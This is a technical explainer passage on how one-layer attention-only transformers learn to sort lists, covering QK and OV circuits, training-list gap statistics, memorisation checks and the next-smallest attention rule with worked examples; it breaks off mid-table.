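# How small trained transformers sort lists by attending to the next-smallest element

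## The sorting task and the parts of a one-layer attention-only transformer

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and at each position scores every token that could come next. Large language models are transformers with many layers and billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), far too many for anyone to follow one computation from start to finish. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. Its researchers often practise on tiny transformers trained on tasks whose right answers they know exactly, such as sorting a short list of numbers. A transformer with a single layer can learn to do this almost perfectly. In the simplest cases, the groups that analysed such models found the same procedure, in which the model attends to the smallest number in the list that is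 larger than the one just written, then copies it to the output.

### The task as a sequence of tokens

The shuffled list, a separator token and the sorted list form one sequence:

7 5 12 3 SEP 3 5 7 12

SEP marks the end of the shuffled half. From SEP onward, the model must predict the next token at each position, so it predicts the first sorted number at SEP and each later one at the position of the sorted number before it.

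| Token at the position | 7 | 5 | 12 | 3 | SEP | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token to predict | – | – | – | – | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | – |

The dashes stand for predictions that *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) leaves out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The shuffled half is random, so the model can't learn to predict it, and no number follows the last sorted one.

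*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry et al., 2026) defines the task in general form. The unsorted list contains $K$ different integers $x_1, \dots, x_K$, drawn at random from 1 to $N$. The reordering $s$ sorts them, so that $x_{s(1)}$ is the smallest. The model must produce $x_{s(1)}$ at the separator and $x_{s(i+1)}$ at $x_{s(i)}$. The gap at that position is $x_{s(i+1)} - x_{s(i)}$. In the example, the gaps are 2, 2 and 5.

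Because no number occurs twice, the list and the last number written determine the next one, so the model doesn't need to count how many numbers it has written. If lists could contain repeats, a 5 might have to follow a 5, and the model would have to count the 5s it had already written.

The model receives each number as a vocabulary entry with no numerical value attached. Before training, the entry for 7 is no more similar to the entry for 8 than to the entry for 40, so the model has to learn the order of the numbers from the training examples.

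During training, the input already includes the correctly sorted list, so a single run of the model gives predictions at every position. In use, the model starts with only the unsorted list and the separator, and each number it outputs becomes the next input token. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is the whole computation from tokens to scores. Vectors here are rows, multiplied by matrices on the right, as in TransformerLens, a software library for examining small transformers. Urdshals and Urdshals follow the same convention. The example sizes here come from their baseline model: a vocabulary of 52 tokens (the numbers 0 to 50 and the separator), vectors of 96 numbers at each position, and two attention heads that work with vectors of 48 numbers.

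After the model writes the 5, the sequence is 7 5 12 3 SEP 3 5, and the correct next token is 7.

**Embedding.** The model turns the token at position $i$ into a vector:

$$x_i = t_i W_E + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is a row of 52 entries with a 1 in the token's entry and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying it by the embedding matrix $W_E$ (52 by 96) picks out one row of the matrix. The positional embedding $p_i$ is a second learned vector that depends only on the position. The correct output does not depend on the order of the shuffled list, so a sorting model can in principle do without $p_i$, and Gatmiry and colleagues leave it out.

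**The residual stream.** The model keeps a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which starts as the vector $x_i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a matrix multiplication and writes to it by adding its output.

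**Queries, keys and values.** An attention head is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. It starts by computing three vectors at each position:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

Each matrix is 96 by 48. The query $q_i$ encodes what information is relevant to position $i$, and the key $k_j$ encodes what information is available at position $j$. The value $v_j$ is the content the head moves to position $i$ if it attends to $j$. The query token is the token at the querying position, here the 5 just written, and a key token is any token the head may attend to.

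**Scores.** The head compares the query with each key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The divisor is the square root of the head size, here $\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$. Dot products tend to grow as vectors get more entries, and the division offsets that.

The **causal mask** then sets the score of every position later than $i$ to minus infinity, so the head can't attend to those positions. During training, the correct next number is one place ahead in the sequence, and without the mask the model could copy it. The whole shuffled list comes before the separator, so everything needed for sorting stays visible. The numbers already written stay visible too, so at the second 5 the head can attend to two 3s and two 5s.

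**Softmax.** The remaining scores become positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. A key that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much attention, and one that scores five points higher gets nearly 150 times as much. Every visible token gets a weight above zero, so each contributes at least slightly to the result.

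**Weighted sum and output matrix.** The head averages the values with these weights, and a last matrix $W_O$ (48 by 96) brings the average back to the width of the residual stream:

$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The model adds $o_i$ to the stream at position $i$. If there are several heads, each has its own four matrices, works independently and adds its own output. Textbooks usually describe the heads' results as being concatenated and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent. The additive one makes it easier to see what each head contributes.

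**Unembedding.** The matrix $W_U$ (96 by 52) turns the final content of the stream into one score per vocabulary entry:

$$\ell_i = \Big(x_i + \sum_{h} o_i^{h}\Big) W_U$$

These scores are the logits, and the model's answer is the token with the highest logit. Another softmax would turn the logits into probabilities without changing their order. After the 5, a model that sorts correctly gives its highest logit to 7.

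Most transformers follow each attention layer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. An attention-only transformer has no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues dropped them from their models partly because they had had much less success understanding them. Without MLPs, every step above multiplies by a fixed matrix, except the softmax and, in models that have it, layer normalisation. Researchers can therefore multiply these matrices together before running the model on any list.

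### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

There is little point in inspecting a query vector or the residual stream directly, because their individual coordinates need not mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match and get a model with identical behaviour. Since tokens do have meaning, Elhage and colleagues multiply out chains of matrices that begin and end at tokens, which here gives tables whose rows and columns are labelled by numbers.

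Leave the positional embeddings aside for now, so that $x_i = t_i W_E$. The dot product inside the attention score becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j = t_i \,\big(W_E W_Q W_K^{T} W_E^{T}\big)\, t_j^{T}$$

The bracket no longer depends on the input. It is the QK circuit:

$$\text{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^{T} W_E^{T}$$

The same substitution works on the output side. If the head gave all of its attention to one token $t_j$, it would add $t_j W_E W_V W_O W_U$ to the logits. The matrix in that expression is the OV circuit:

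$$\text{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

Both tables are 52 by 52 in the running example, and every head has its own pair.

| | QK circuit | OV circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A row belongs to | a query token | a token that receives attention |
| A column belongs to | a key token | a possible output |
| An entry is | the score of that key for that query, before scaling and softmax | the change in that output's logit under full attention |
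| The diagonal holds | the score of a number for another copy of itself | the effect of a number on its own logit |

The entry in row 5, column 7 of the QK circuit is the attention score that a 7 gets when the model has just written a 5. The entry in row 7, column 7 of the OV circuit is how much attending fully to the 7 raises the logit of 7. If the head puts 60% of its attention on the 7, it adds 60% of that amount.

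Entries in the QK circuit can be compared within a row but not down a column. The softmax is applied to each query separately and ignores any constant added to all of that query's scores, so a row of large numbers may produce the same attention as a row of small ones. Elhage and colleagues note that there is no clearly right way to put different queries on a common scale. Similarly, in the OV circuit, adding a constant to a whole row raises every logit equally and does not change the prediction, so an entry matters only relative to the rest of its row.

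A strong diagonal in the QK circuit would hinder sorting, because the 5 just written would attend to itself and to the 5 in the shuffled list, and neither is the next number. The entries that matter for sorting are to the right of the diagonal, where the key is larger than the query. In the OV circuit, a strong positive diagonal is a sign of copying, which means that attending to a number raises that number's logit. A negative diagonal means that the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Copying also occurs in language models, and Elhage and colleagues judged that ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree.

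Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two tables separately, even though the model always uses them together. They imagine running the model once and recording its attention weights, which depend only on the QK side, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the OV circuit completely describes each head's share of that function.

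The separation also exposes a limit on what one head can do. Attending to a token has the same effect whatever the query is. This causes errors in language. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The restriction suits sorting, because when the head attends to the 7, the right output is 7 whether the query is a 5, a 6 or the separator.

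Heatmaps from different studies can have their axes swapped, so it helps to check the axes before comparing them. Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns and write the OV circuit in the reverse order, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, which puts the outputs on the rows and the attended tokens on the columns.

The tables also leave out the effects of positional embeddings. In a model that has them, the full attention score also includes terms for the interactions between positions and tokens and between pairs of positions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits the QK circuit of a one-layer model into a position-independent part and a position-dependent part, so that the size of the second can be checked instead of assumed.

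### The direct path, layer normalisation and ablation

The term $t_i W_E W_U$ in the logits does not involve attention. It comes from the direct path, in which the token's own embedding stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding unchanged. The matrix $W_E W_U$ is a table of this path's contributions to the logits, with a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible output.

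The direct path has no access to the list. After a 5, it can score 6 and 7 above 40, since near neighbours are more likely to come next, but it must give the same scores for every list that contains a 5. For lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, its best guess is always one more than the current number, and 0 at the separator. This guess is right 10 times in 51, or about 20% of the time, so any higher accuracy has to come from attention.

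A trained model may hardly use the direct path. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* examines a one-layer model whose head attends most to the largest tokens, and reports direct-path values about twenty times smaller than the typical differences in the token part of the OV circuit. That model did not sort lists, so the direct path is still worth checking in one that does, and the check takes only one matrix multiplication.

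Layer normalisation is an optional step that many transformers apply before a layer reads from the residual stream, and again before the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The scale and shift are fixed, so a researcher can fold them into the neighbouring matrices. The division cannot be folded in this way because the divisor depends on the input, so Elhage and colleagues say that layer normalisation merges into the weights only "up to a variable scaling".

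In the sorter, layer normalisation's division matters more before the attention head than before the unembedding. Before the attention head, each token has its own divisor, so a QK circuit computed from raw embeddings can rank two close keys in the wrong order. Normalising the rows of $W_E$ before multiplying removes most of this problem. Before the unembedding, the division scales all the logits at a position by the same factor, so apart from the effect of the learned shift, it changes the model's confidence but not its answer.

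The analysis so far examines the weights without running the model. Ablation complements it by removing a component and running the model to see what it can no longer do. Researchers remove a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Using the average disrupts the model less, because the other components have adapted to what the head usually adds, and replacing that with zeros may cause damage unrelated to the head's function. Gatmiry and colleagues use ablation to test whether a sorter with two attention layers needs the second one.

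A large drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on the component. A small drop is harder to interpret because other parts of the network may make up for the missing one. Urdshals and Urdshals note that this effect, called self-repair, is known from the language model GPT-2.

### Where the question came from

Researchers knew early on that one layer is enough for sorting. Gatmiry and colleagues credit Weiss and colleagues (2021) with training a single-layer transformer that sorted with accuracy close to 1 at the lengths it was trained on. It was still unclear how such a model sorts.

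Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who helped develop the circuits framework, included that question in a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability around the end of 2022. The algorithmic tasks included sorting fixed-length lists, in nearly the format above. He rated this a good problem for beginners, one that would take a few days to two weeks after some preparation. The next item was sorting lists of varying length. Nanda recommended such tasks because the models are tiny and the correct behaviour is fully known, so researchers can check an explanation against it.

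Several groups took up the task from 2023 on, and five studies carry most of what is known:

- For an online hackathon, Bagiński and Kolly, in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, trained one-layer attention-only models on lists without repeats, varied the number of heads, the list length and the vocabulary, and also looked at models with no attention layer at all.
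- Qi and Zhong, who name Nanda's list as their inspiration, spent a bootcamp in January 2023 on single-head models, with and without repeated numbers in the lists and with and without the causal mask.
- Callum McDougall set a two-head sorting model as the October 2023 puzzle in a monthly series of interpretability challenges, and published a solution the month after.
- Urdshals and Urdshals took over McDougall's set-up and followed the QK and OV circuits through training, to see when the heads take on separate roles and which features of the training lists decide those roles.
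- Gatmiry and colleagues gave the task to transformers with two attention layers, and with MLPs, and tested them on lists longer than any in training.

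## Choosing the training lists and the model

The easiest sorting model to interpret has one attention layer, one head and no MLPs, and is trained on lists without repeats. Bagiński and Kolly found the clearest attention pattern in models with a single head, and more complex algorithms in models with several. The other studies varied this setup in different ways, and some of the changes affected what the models learned.

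| | Qi and Zhong | McDougall; Urdshals and Urdshals | Gatmiry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a list | 10 from 0–14 without repeats, or 10 from 0–9 with repeats | 10 from 0–50, no repeats | usually 16 from 1–N, no repeats, N mostly 128 to 512 |
| Attention layers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads per layer | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Width of the residual stream | 56 | 96 | usually 64 |
| MLPs | no | no | yes |
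| Positional embeddings | yes | not stated | no |
| Layer normalisation | no | yes | yes |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.005 | not stated |
| Training lists | new lists in every batch | 150,000, reused | new lists in every batch |
| Lists per batch | 1,024 | 512 | 4,096 |
| Length of training | 5,000 to 10,000 batches | varies by model | 60,000 batches |

In the middle column, the architecture is McDougall's, and the weight decay and training figures come from Urdshals and Urdshals. All these models take little compute to train. Qi and Zhong's has about 15,000 weights, and training it on 5,000 batches took around 200 seconds on one data-centre GPU, with most of that time spent generating the lists. A researcher can therefore train several variants before choosing one to analyse.

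### Repeats, length and range

If lists contain repeats, the model has to count them, and Gatmiry and colleagues point out that a single attention layer can't do that without positional embeddings. When Qi and Zhong drew digits uniformly for their training lists, their model did badly on lists with many repeats, such as five 0s and five 1s. So for two thirds of the lists, they first picked a random subset of the digits and then filled the list only from that subset. The model still mixed two methods.

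The range of numbers determines the size of the tables to inspect. For numbers from 0 to 14, a person can read the QK circuit entry by entry. For 0 to 50, it can be read as a heatmap, and for 512 numbers it has over 260,000 entries per head. Range and list length together also determine how far apart neighbouring numbers in the sorted list usually are, and therefore which comparisons the model is trained on.

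### How often each gap occurs

Suppose a list contains $K$ different numbers drawn at random from 1 to $N$. (The range 0 to 50 works the same way, with $N = 51$.) Put imaginary markers at 0 and $N+1$. The $K$ numbers then divide the distance between the markers into $K+1$ steps: one up to the smallest number, $K-1$ gaps, and one from the largest number to the upper marker. Rearranging the steps turns one possible list into another, and all lists are equally likely, so every step has the same distribution. The steps add up to $N+1$, which gives the mean:

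$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

For the chance of one particular gap $g$, take the $i$-th and $(i+1)$-th numbers of the sorted list and count the lists in which they lie exactly $g$ apart. From any such list, delete the larger of the two and the $g-1$ unused numbers just below it. That leaves $K-1$ chosen numbers in a row of $N-g$. Putting $g$ numbers back after the $i$-th choice, with the last of them chosen, recovers the original list, so the two sets of lists match one to one. Hence

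$$P(\text{gap} = g) = \frac{\binom{N-g}{K-1}}{\binom{N}{K}}, \qquad 1 \le g \le N-K+1$$

For a gap of 1 this simplifies to $K/N$. Summing over all larger gaps gives

$$P(\text{gap} \ge g) = \frac{\binom{N-g+1}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

With 10 numbers from 51, the mean gap is $52/11 \approx 4.7$. A gap of 1 has a chance of $10/51$, or about 20%. A gap of 20 or more has a chance of

$$\frac{\binom{32}{10}}{\binom{51}{10}} = \frac{64{,}512{,}240}{12{,}777{,}711{,}870} \approx 0.5\%$$

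The same distribution has a variance of 14.7. Urdshals and Urdshals report that variance and a mean of 4.7 for their training lists, so the formula describes those lists.

| | 10 from 15 | 10 from 51 | 16 from 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sorted lists | 3,003 | 12.8 billion | about 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Mean gap | 1.5 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| Gap of 1 | 67% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Gap of 10 or more | impossible | 12% | 29% |
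| Gap of 20 or more | impossible | 0.5% | 6% |
| Largest possible gap | 6 | 42 | 113 |

These percentages matter because the loss is an average over predictions, so rare kinds of prediction have little influence on the weights. The 150,000 lists of Urdshals and Urdshals contain 1.35 million gaps. There are 50 pairs of numbers that lie 1 apart, and each pair turns up as neighbours about 5,300 times in one pass through the lists. The 460 pairs that lie 20 to 42 apart turn up as neighbours about 15 times each on average, and the widest of them almost never do. Distant numbers often occur in the same list, but the head should usually attend to a nearer number instead. Training therefore mostly lowers the attention score for a distant number and seldom raises it.

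The trained model had higher losses on gaps that were rare in its training data. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the part of the QK circuits that does the sorting into nine blocks. The five blocks that touch the diagonal, where small gaps fall, cover about 99% of the predictions after the first number, with mean losses between 0.02 and 0.04. Three blocks further out together cover 0.9% and have mean losses between 0.30 and 0.62. The remaining block never came up in the training data. An irregular patch far from the diagonal of a heatmap may thus reflect a lack of training examples, and a researcher should check how often its gaps occur before looking for a purpose in it. Lists with rare gaps are also a natural place to look for the model's errors.

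One could try to even out the training by choosing the gaps directly. Urdshals and Urdshals did this in some experiments, mainly to see how the gaps affect the roles of the heads. They drew nine gaps uniformly from an allowed range, added them up to make a list, discarded lists that ran past 50, and shifted the others by a random amount. There is a limit to how common this can make large gaps, because the nine gaps must fit between 0 and 50, so their mean can't exceed 50/9, or about 5.6. Even when Urdshals and Urdshals allowed gaps up to 25, the mean stayed near 5.2, because most lists with several large gaps ran past 50.

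Shorter lists produce larger gaps but fewer small ones. Gatmiry and colleagues varied the length of the training lists while keeping the range fixed at 256. Their models handled small gaps better after training on long lists, and large gaps better after training on short ones. Since no single length trains every gap well, it makes sense to choose one that commonly produces the gaps of interest, and to report the gap distribution along with the accuracy.

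### Ruling out memorisation

Qi and Zhong's range is so small that their model may have memorized the answers. Ten different numbers from 0 to 14 can form only 3,003 sorted lists, while 5,000 batches of 1,024 come to about 5.1 million training lists, so each sorted list appears about 1,700 times on average. Their model sorts all 3,003 correctly, but that doesn't rule out memorization. Neither does a random test set, because it contains no sorted list that is new to the model.

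Each of the 3,003 sets of ten numbers has about 3.6 million orderings, so there are nearly 11 billion possible inputs. Training covers roughly 0.05% of them, so the model can't have stored its inputs one by one. At most it could have stored the 3,003 sets, and to use them it would have to identify which ten numbers were present before choosing an answer.

An attention-only model with one layer can hardly memorize individual lists. Apart from the effect of position, it uses the same 15-by-15 table of attention scores for all 3,003 lists, and it has no MLP that could treat one combination of numbers as a special case. Qi and Zhong also name weight decay as a safeguard against memorization, but the stronger evidence is in the model's weights, where they found one regular attention pattern that accounts for nearly all the lists.

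The exception is the largest gap. A gap of 6 fits into ten numbers from 0 to 14 only if every other gap is 1, which leaves nine lists, one for each place where the gap can fall. After a number $q$, the pattern in the weights favours another copy of $q$ over $q+6$, even when $q+6$ is the correct next number. The model still sorts these lists correctly, and Qi and Zhong think the most likely reason is that all nine appeared in training. This suggests that training adjusted the weights until a few familiar lists came out right, though that is less than storing a table of answers. A more direct test would be to withhold every ordering of some lists from training, then test the model on them.

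With larger ranges, the problem mostly disappears. The 150,000 lists Urdshals and Urdshals used for training cover at most about 0.001% of the 12.8 billion possible sorted lists. Their longest runs train on the same lists more than 500 times, so they checked that no training sequence recurs in the validation lists, which they used only for testing. They also found no difference between the losses on the two sets. Gatmiry and colleagues generate new lists for every batch, about 246 million in a full run. With 16 numbers from 128, the same list is very unlikely to appear twice.

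### Heads, layers and width

One head is enough for accurate sorting. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a one-head version of McDougall's model for an earlier post, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* (2024), and it reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps. With two heads, neither head's tables explain the answer alone, so a one-head model is better for establishing the basic procedure. A two-head model is useful for studying how components divide a task.

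MLPs make attention a less reliable guide to a model's output. In some of Gatmiry and colleagues' models, only the first attention layer does the attending, and the prediction is often right even when the largest attention weight falls on a wrong number. They suspect that the MLPs and the unembedding pick the right number out of several candidates. In such a model, the QK and OV circuits account for only part of the computation. Leaving out the MLPs avoids this problem but makes the model less like a language model.

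Gatmiry and colleagues trained models with two attention layers, keeping the order of the training data fixed and changing only the random starting weights. Some models came to depend on the second layer, while others did not. A wider residual stream made this dependence less common. With numbers up to 256, every model of width 32 needed the second layer, and no model of width 80 did. A larger range of numbers made the dependence more common, with nearly all models managing without the second layer at $N = 64$ and most needing it at $N = 512$. The second layer seems to come into use when the task is hard for the width available. Whatever the architecture, training from several random starts is safer than generalising from one model.

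### Positional embeddings, layer normalisation and weight decay

Gatmiry and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out positional embeddings. They wanted to test models on lists longer than those in training, and they argue that a model which encodes absolute positions can't generalise to longer lists. In early experiments, positional embeddings also led to algorithms that were harder to interpret, in which each token attended to itself and the model needed this to sort accurately. Qi and Zhong kept the embeddings and still found a readable pattern, so embeddings don't always make a model hard to interpret. For lists without repeats, they have little benefit, and leaving them out means the researcher has less to check.

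The choice about layer normalisation depends on weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, so that weights which do little to reduce the loss fade away. Urdshals and Urdshals tried their two-head model with and without each:

| Layer normalisation | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100% accuracy, clean QK and OV circuits |
| yes | no | sorts well, lowest loss of all their models, noisier circuits |
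| no | yes | slow learning, about 90% accuracy after 60,000 steps |
| no | no | 100% accuracy, much noisier circuits |

The fourth row shows that sorting doesn't need layer normalisation, although the third might suggest it does. Urdshals and Urdshals speculate that, without normalisation, weight decay pushes the circuits into simple patterns that can't sort. Qi and Zhong's results fit that explanation, since their model has no layer normalisation and sorts perfectly with a weight decay fifty times smaller. But their task is also much easier, so the comparison can't show whether the explanation is right.

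A model without layer normalisation is easier to analyse exactly, but someone who drops it should keep the weight decay weak and check the accuracy before interpreting any heatmaps. Weight decay makes a trained model easier to interpret but raises the loss somewhat, and it makes the model look tidier than the task requires. The copying diagonal in the OV circuit and the band above the diagonal in the QK circuit both still appeared in the model that kept layer normalisation but had no weight decay, so weight decay did not create the basic pattern.

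## The next-smallest rule, worked through with numbers

McDougall describes the procedure as "attend back to (and copy) the first token which is larger than me". "Me" is the number just written, and "first" refers to sorted order, not position. In the list 7 5 12 3, the first number from the left that is larger than 3 is 7, but the head should attend to 5. The next-smallest rule is therefore to attend to, and then output, the smallest number in the list that is larger than the number just written.

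### The rule as a condition on scores

An attention head scores each key against the query separately, so key 5 gets the same score for query 3 whether or not the list also contains a 4. For each query, the head therefore needs a ranking of the whole vocabulary that puts the right number first in any list.

Write $s(q,k)$ for the score of key $k$ when the model has just written $q$. Two conditions are enough:

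- $s(q,k) > s(q,k')$ whenever $q < k < k'$. Among the numbers larger than the query, a smaller one scores higher.
- $s(q,k) > s(q,j)$ whenever $j \le q < k$. Every number larger than the query, however distant, scores higher than the query itself and everything below it.

In a row that meets both conditions, the scores are low for keys up to and including the query, jump to their highest value just above the query, and then fall as the keys grow. The separator must also score low as a key. As a query, it should act like a number smaller than all the others, so that its scores fall from the smallest number to the largest. In McDougall's model, the separator attends to the smallest number.

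A model can break these conditions for gaps that never occur in its lists, as Qi and Zhong's model does for gaps of 7 or more.

### From the separator to the last output

The scores in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a key $k$ larger than the query $q$ scores $-a(k-q-1)$, so the number directly above the query scores 0 and each further unit lowers the score by $a$. All other keys score $-20$, and the separator counts as $-1$ when it is the query. Writing the score as a function of $k-q$ is a simplification, but a reasonable one, because *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* argues that attention should depend only on the difference between two numbers, away from the ends of the number range.

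With $a = 1$, the list 7 5 12 3 gives:

| Query | Larger numbers in view | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 3, 5, 7, 12 | 0.867 on 3, 0.117 on 5, 0.016 on 7, 0.000 on 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 7, 12 | 0.880 on 5, 0.119 on 7, 0.001 on 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 7, 12 | 0.993 on 7, 0.007 on 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 12 | 1.000 on 12 | 12 |

At the final 12 there is no larger number left, but training ignores the prediction there.

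The numbers already written stay in the context, but the rule works without distinguishing them from the unsorted list. When the model has just written the 7, the context is 7 5 12 3 SEP 3 5 7. The written numbers are 3, 5 and 7, and none of them is larger than the query, 7. As Urdshals and Urdshals point out, the smallest number larger than the query therefore always comes from the unsorted list.

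This holds as long as the output so far is correct. If the model writes 7 straight after 3, the next output is 12 and the 5 never appears, because the head only selects from numbers larger than the last one written. Writing a number that was never in the list does less damage. If the model writes 6 after 5, the next output is still 7.

### How steep the scores must be

For query 3, the larger keys 5, 7 and 12 score $-1$, $-3$ and $-8$ when $a = 1$. Their exponentials are 0.3679, 0.0498 and 0.0003, which add up to 0.4180, and dividing by that sum gives the weights in the table. Halving the slope spreads the attention out:

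| Fall per unit | Weight on 5 | Weight on 7 | Weight on 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.715 | 0.263 | 0.022 |

These scores have been divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. With a head size of 48, a fall of 1 per unit here is a fall of 6.9 per unit in a QK circuit plotted before scaling.

Two numbers that lie one apart differ in score by $a$, so the nearer one gets $e^a$ times as much attention. The hardest case is a list that contains every number directly above the query. The weights are then in the proportions $1, e^{-a}, e^{-2a}, \dots$, and since this series adds up to less than $1/(1-e^{-a})$, the next number gets

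$$A_{\text{next}} > 1 - e^{-a}$$

To guarantee it a share $p$, the slope must be at least

$$a = \ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

A slope of 0.5 guarantees the next-smallest number only 39% of the attention, and a slope of 1 guarantees it 63%. Guaranteeing 90% takes a slope of 2.3, and guaranteeing 99% takes 4.6. Longer lists don't change these figures, because each further number adds less than the one before.

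The attention on low-scoring keys adds up. If $n$ keys each score $m$ below the next number, together they get $n e^{-m}$ times its attention, so $m$ must exceed $\ln n$ for the next number to get more attention than all of them combined. Gatmiry and colleagues derive the same condition for models that find the minimum of a list, where the lower-scoring keys are copies of the second-smallest value. When the model sorts ten numbers, it makes its last prediction with 20 tokens in context, 19 of which are not larger than the query. The largest number must then score $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ above each of them to get half the attention, and about 7.5 above to get 99%.

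If the output weights only copy, the next number only needs the largest share of the attention, which can be far below 99%, and any positive slope gives it that. But the rows of a trained QK circuit aren't perfectly straight. If each score can be off by up to $e$ in either direction, two numbers one apart are sure to stay in the right order only if the slope $a > 2e$. A steeper slope also raises the probability of the correct number, which lowers the loss. If full attention to a number raises its logit by 10 and leaves the other 51 outputs unchanged, then after the 3 the model gives the correct 5 a probability of 99.2% with a slope of 1 and 95.2% with a slope of 0.5.

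A steep slope over a wide range of numbers requires large differences in score. With numbers from 0 to 50, a constant slope of 4.6 would put the score of 50 about 225 points below the score of 1 when the query is 0, and the low-scoring keys would have to lie lower still. Urdshals and Urdshals similarly note that, for weights of a given overall size, the slope can be steeper if it covers a smaller range of numbers. Most lists don't need such a steep slope. In Urdshals and Urdshals' example, the model has just written 10 and must choose between 12 and 15, whose scores differ by three times the slope. Even a slope of 1 favours the 12 by a factor of 20.

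Consecutive numbers lack this margin. Gatmiry and colleagues found that models relying on only one of their two attention layers sorted random lists perfectly but failed on lists made up entirely of consecutive integers. These models also contain MLPs, so the slope may not fully explain the failure.

*Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (Awasthi and Gupta, 2023) avoids the problem by making the slope depend on the length of the list. Awasthi and Gupta constructed a two-layer transformer by hand to prove that it can sort lists, including those with repeated numbers. One of its heads follows the next-smallest rule. For numbers from 1 to $N$, keys at or below the query score 0, and a larger key $k$ scores $N-k+1$. The head multiplies these scores by $3 \ln n$ before the softmax, where $n$ is the length of the list. Each unit of difference in score therefore changes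 the attention by a factor of $n^3$, which is 1,000 for a list of ten.

Awasthi and Gupta then gave trained models a similar length-dependent factor and let each attention layer learn a multiplier for it. They trained two-layer models on lists of up to 20 numbers and tested them on lists of 100. The ordinary model sorted none of the long lists correctly, and the modified one sorted 45%. The experiment suggests that insufficiently sharp attention is a large part of why sorting fails on long lists, though we can't infer from the construction what weights a small attention-only sorter learns.

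### Why a simple distance score fails

It might seem simpler for the head to prefer keys at some fixed distance $c$ above the query:

$$s(q,k) = -(k-q-c)^2$$

This score is easy to build from dot products. It expands to $2(q+c)k - k^2$ plus a term that is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax, so the key only needs to contain $k$ and $k^2$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, uses the same score without the shift $c$ to look up the entry at a given position. The correct position scores at least 1 higher than any other, though with softmax the lookup is only approximate.

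A lookup has an exact target, but the next number in a sorted list can lie at any distance. If its gap is $g$, it scores $-(g-c)^2$, while the query itself, which is also in view, scores $-c^2$. The next number wins only if

$$(g-c)^2 < c^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g < 2c$$

so large gaps need a large $c$. But when the list contains both $q+1$ and $q+2$, the head must prefer $q+1$:

$$(1-c)^2 < (2-c)^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < 1.5$$

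Together these limit the head to gaps below 3. For lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50, the gap formula gives a 64% chance that a gap is 3 or more, so this head would attend to the wrong token at most positions after the separator.

With $c = 1.4$ in the example list, the 5 correctly scores highest after the 3, with $-0.36$ against $-1.96$ for the 3 and $-6.76$ for the 7. After the 7, the 12 should score highest, but it scores $-12.96$, against $-1.96$ for the 7 and $-11.56$ for the 5.

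A model might attend to the number it has just written and cancel it out afterwards. Awasthi and Gupta found something like this in a trained two-layer model. After the second attention layer, the position of a written 43 pointed to both 43 and its successor 78, and the last MLP removed the 43. An attention-only model might use the direct path for the same purpose, since that path depends on the current token. But this wouldn't make the distance score work here. The two 7s take nearly all the attention and leave the 12 with less than 0.001%, so removing the 7 from the output would leave almost no trace of the 12.

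Any score that falls off equally on both sides of $q+c$ leads to the same two inequalities, so the problem isn't specific to squaring. A straight line that falls as $k$ grows doesn't work either, because it always favours the smallest number in view, which is correct only for the separator. The score has to drop sharply on the query's side of $q+c$ and gently on the other.

### Two versions of the rule

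So far, attention has selected the next-smallest number and the output weights have only copied it. Attention could instead exclude the numbers that are too small and attend equally to all the larger ones, and the output weights could then select the minimum of those. Both versions give the same outputs, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy, but they need different weights.

Here are both versions after the 3, again with made-up numbers. Each number affects only its own logit.

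| | Attention selects | Attention filters |
|---|---|---|
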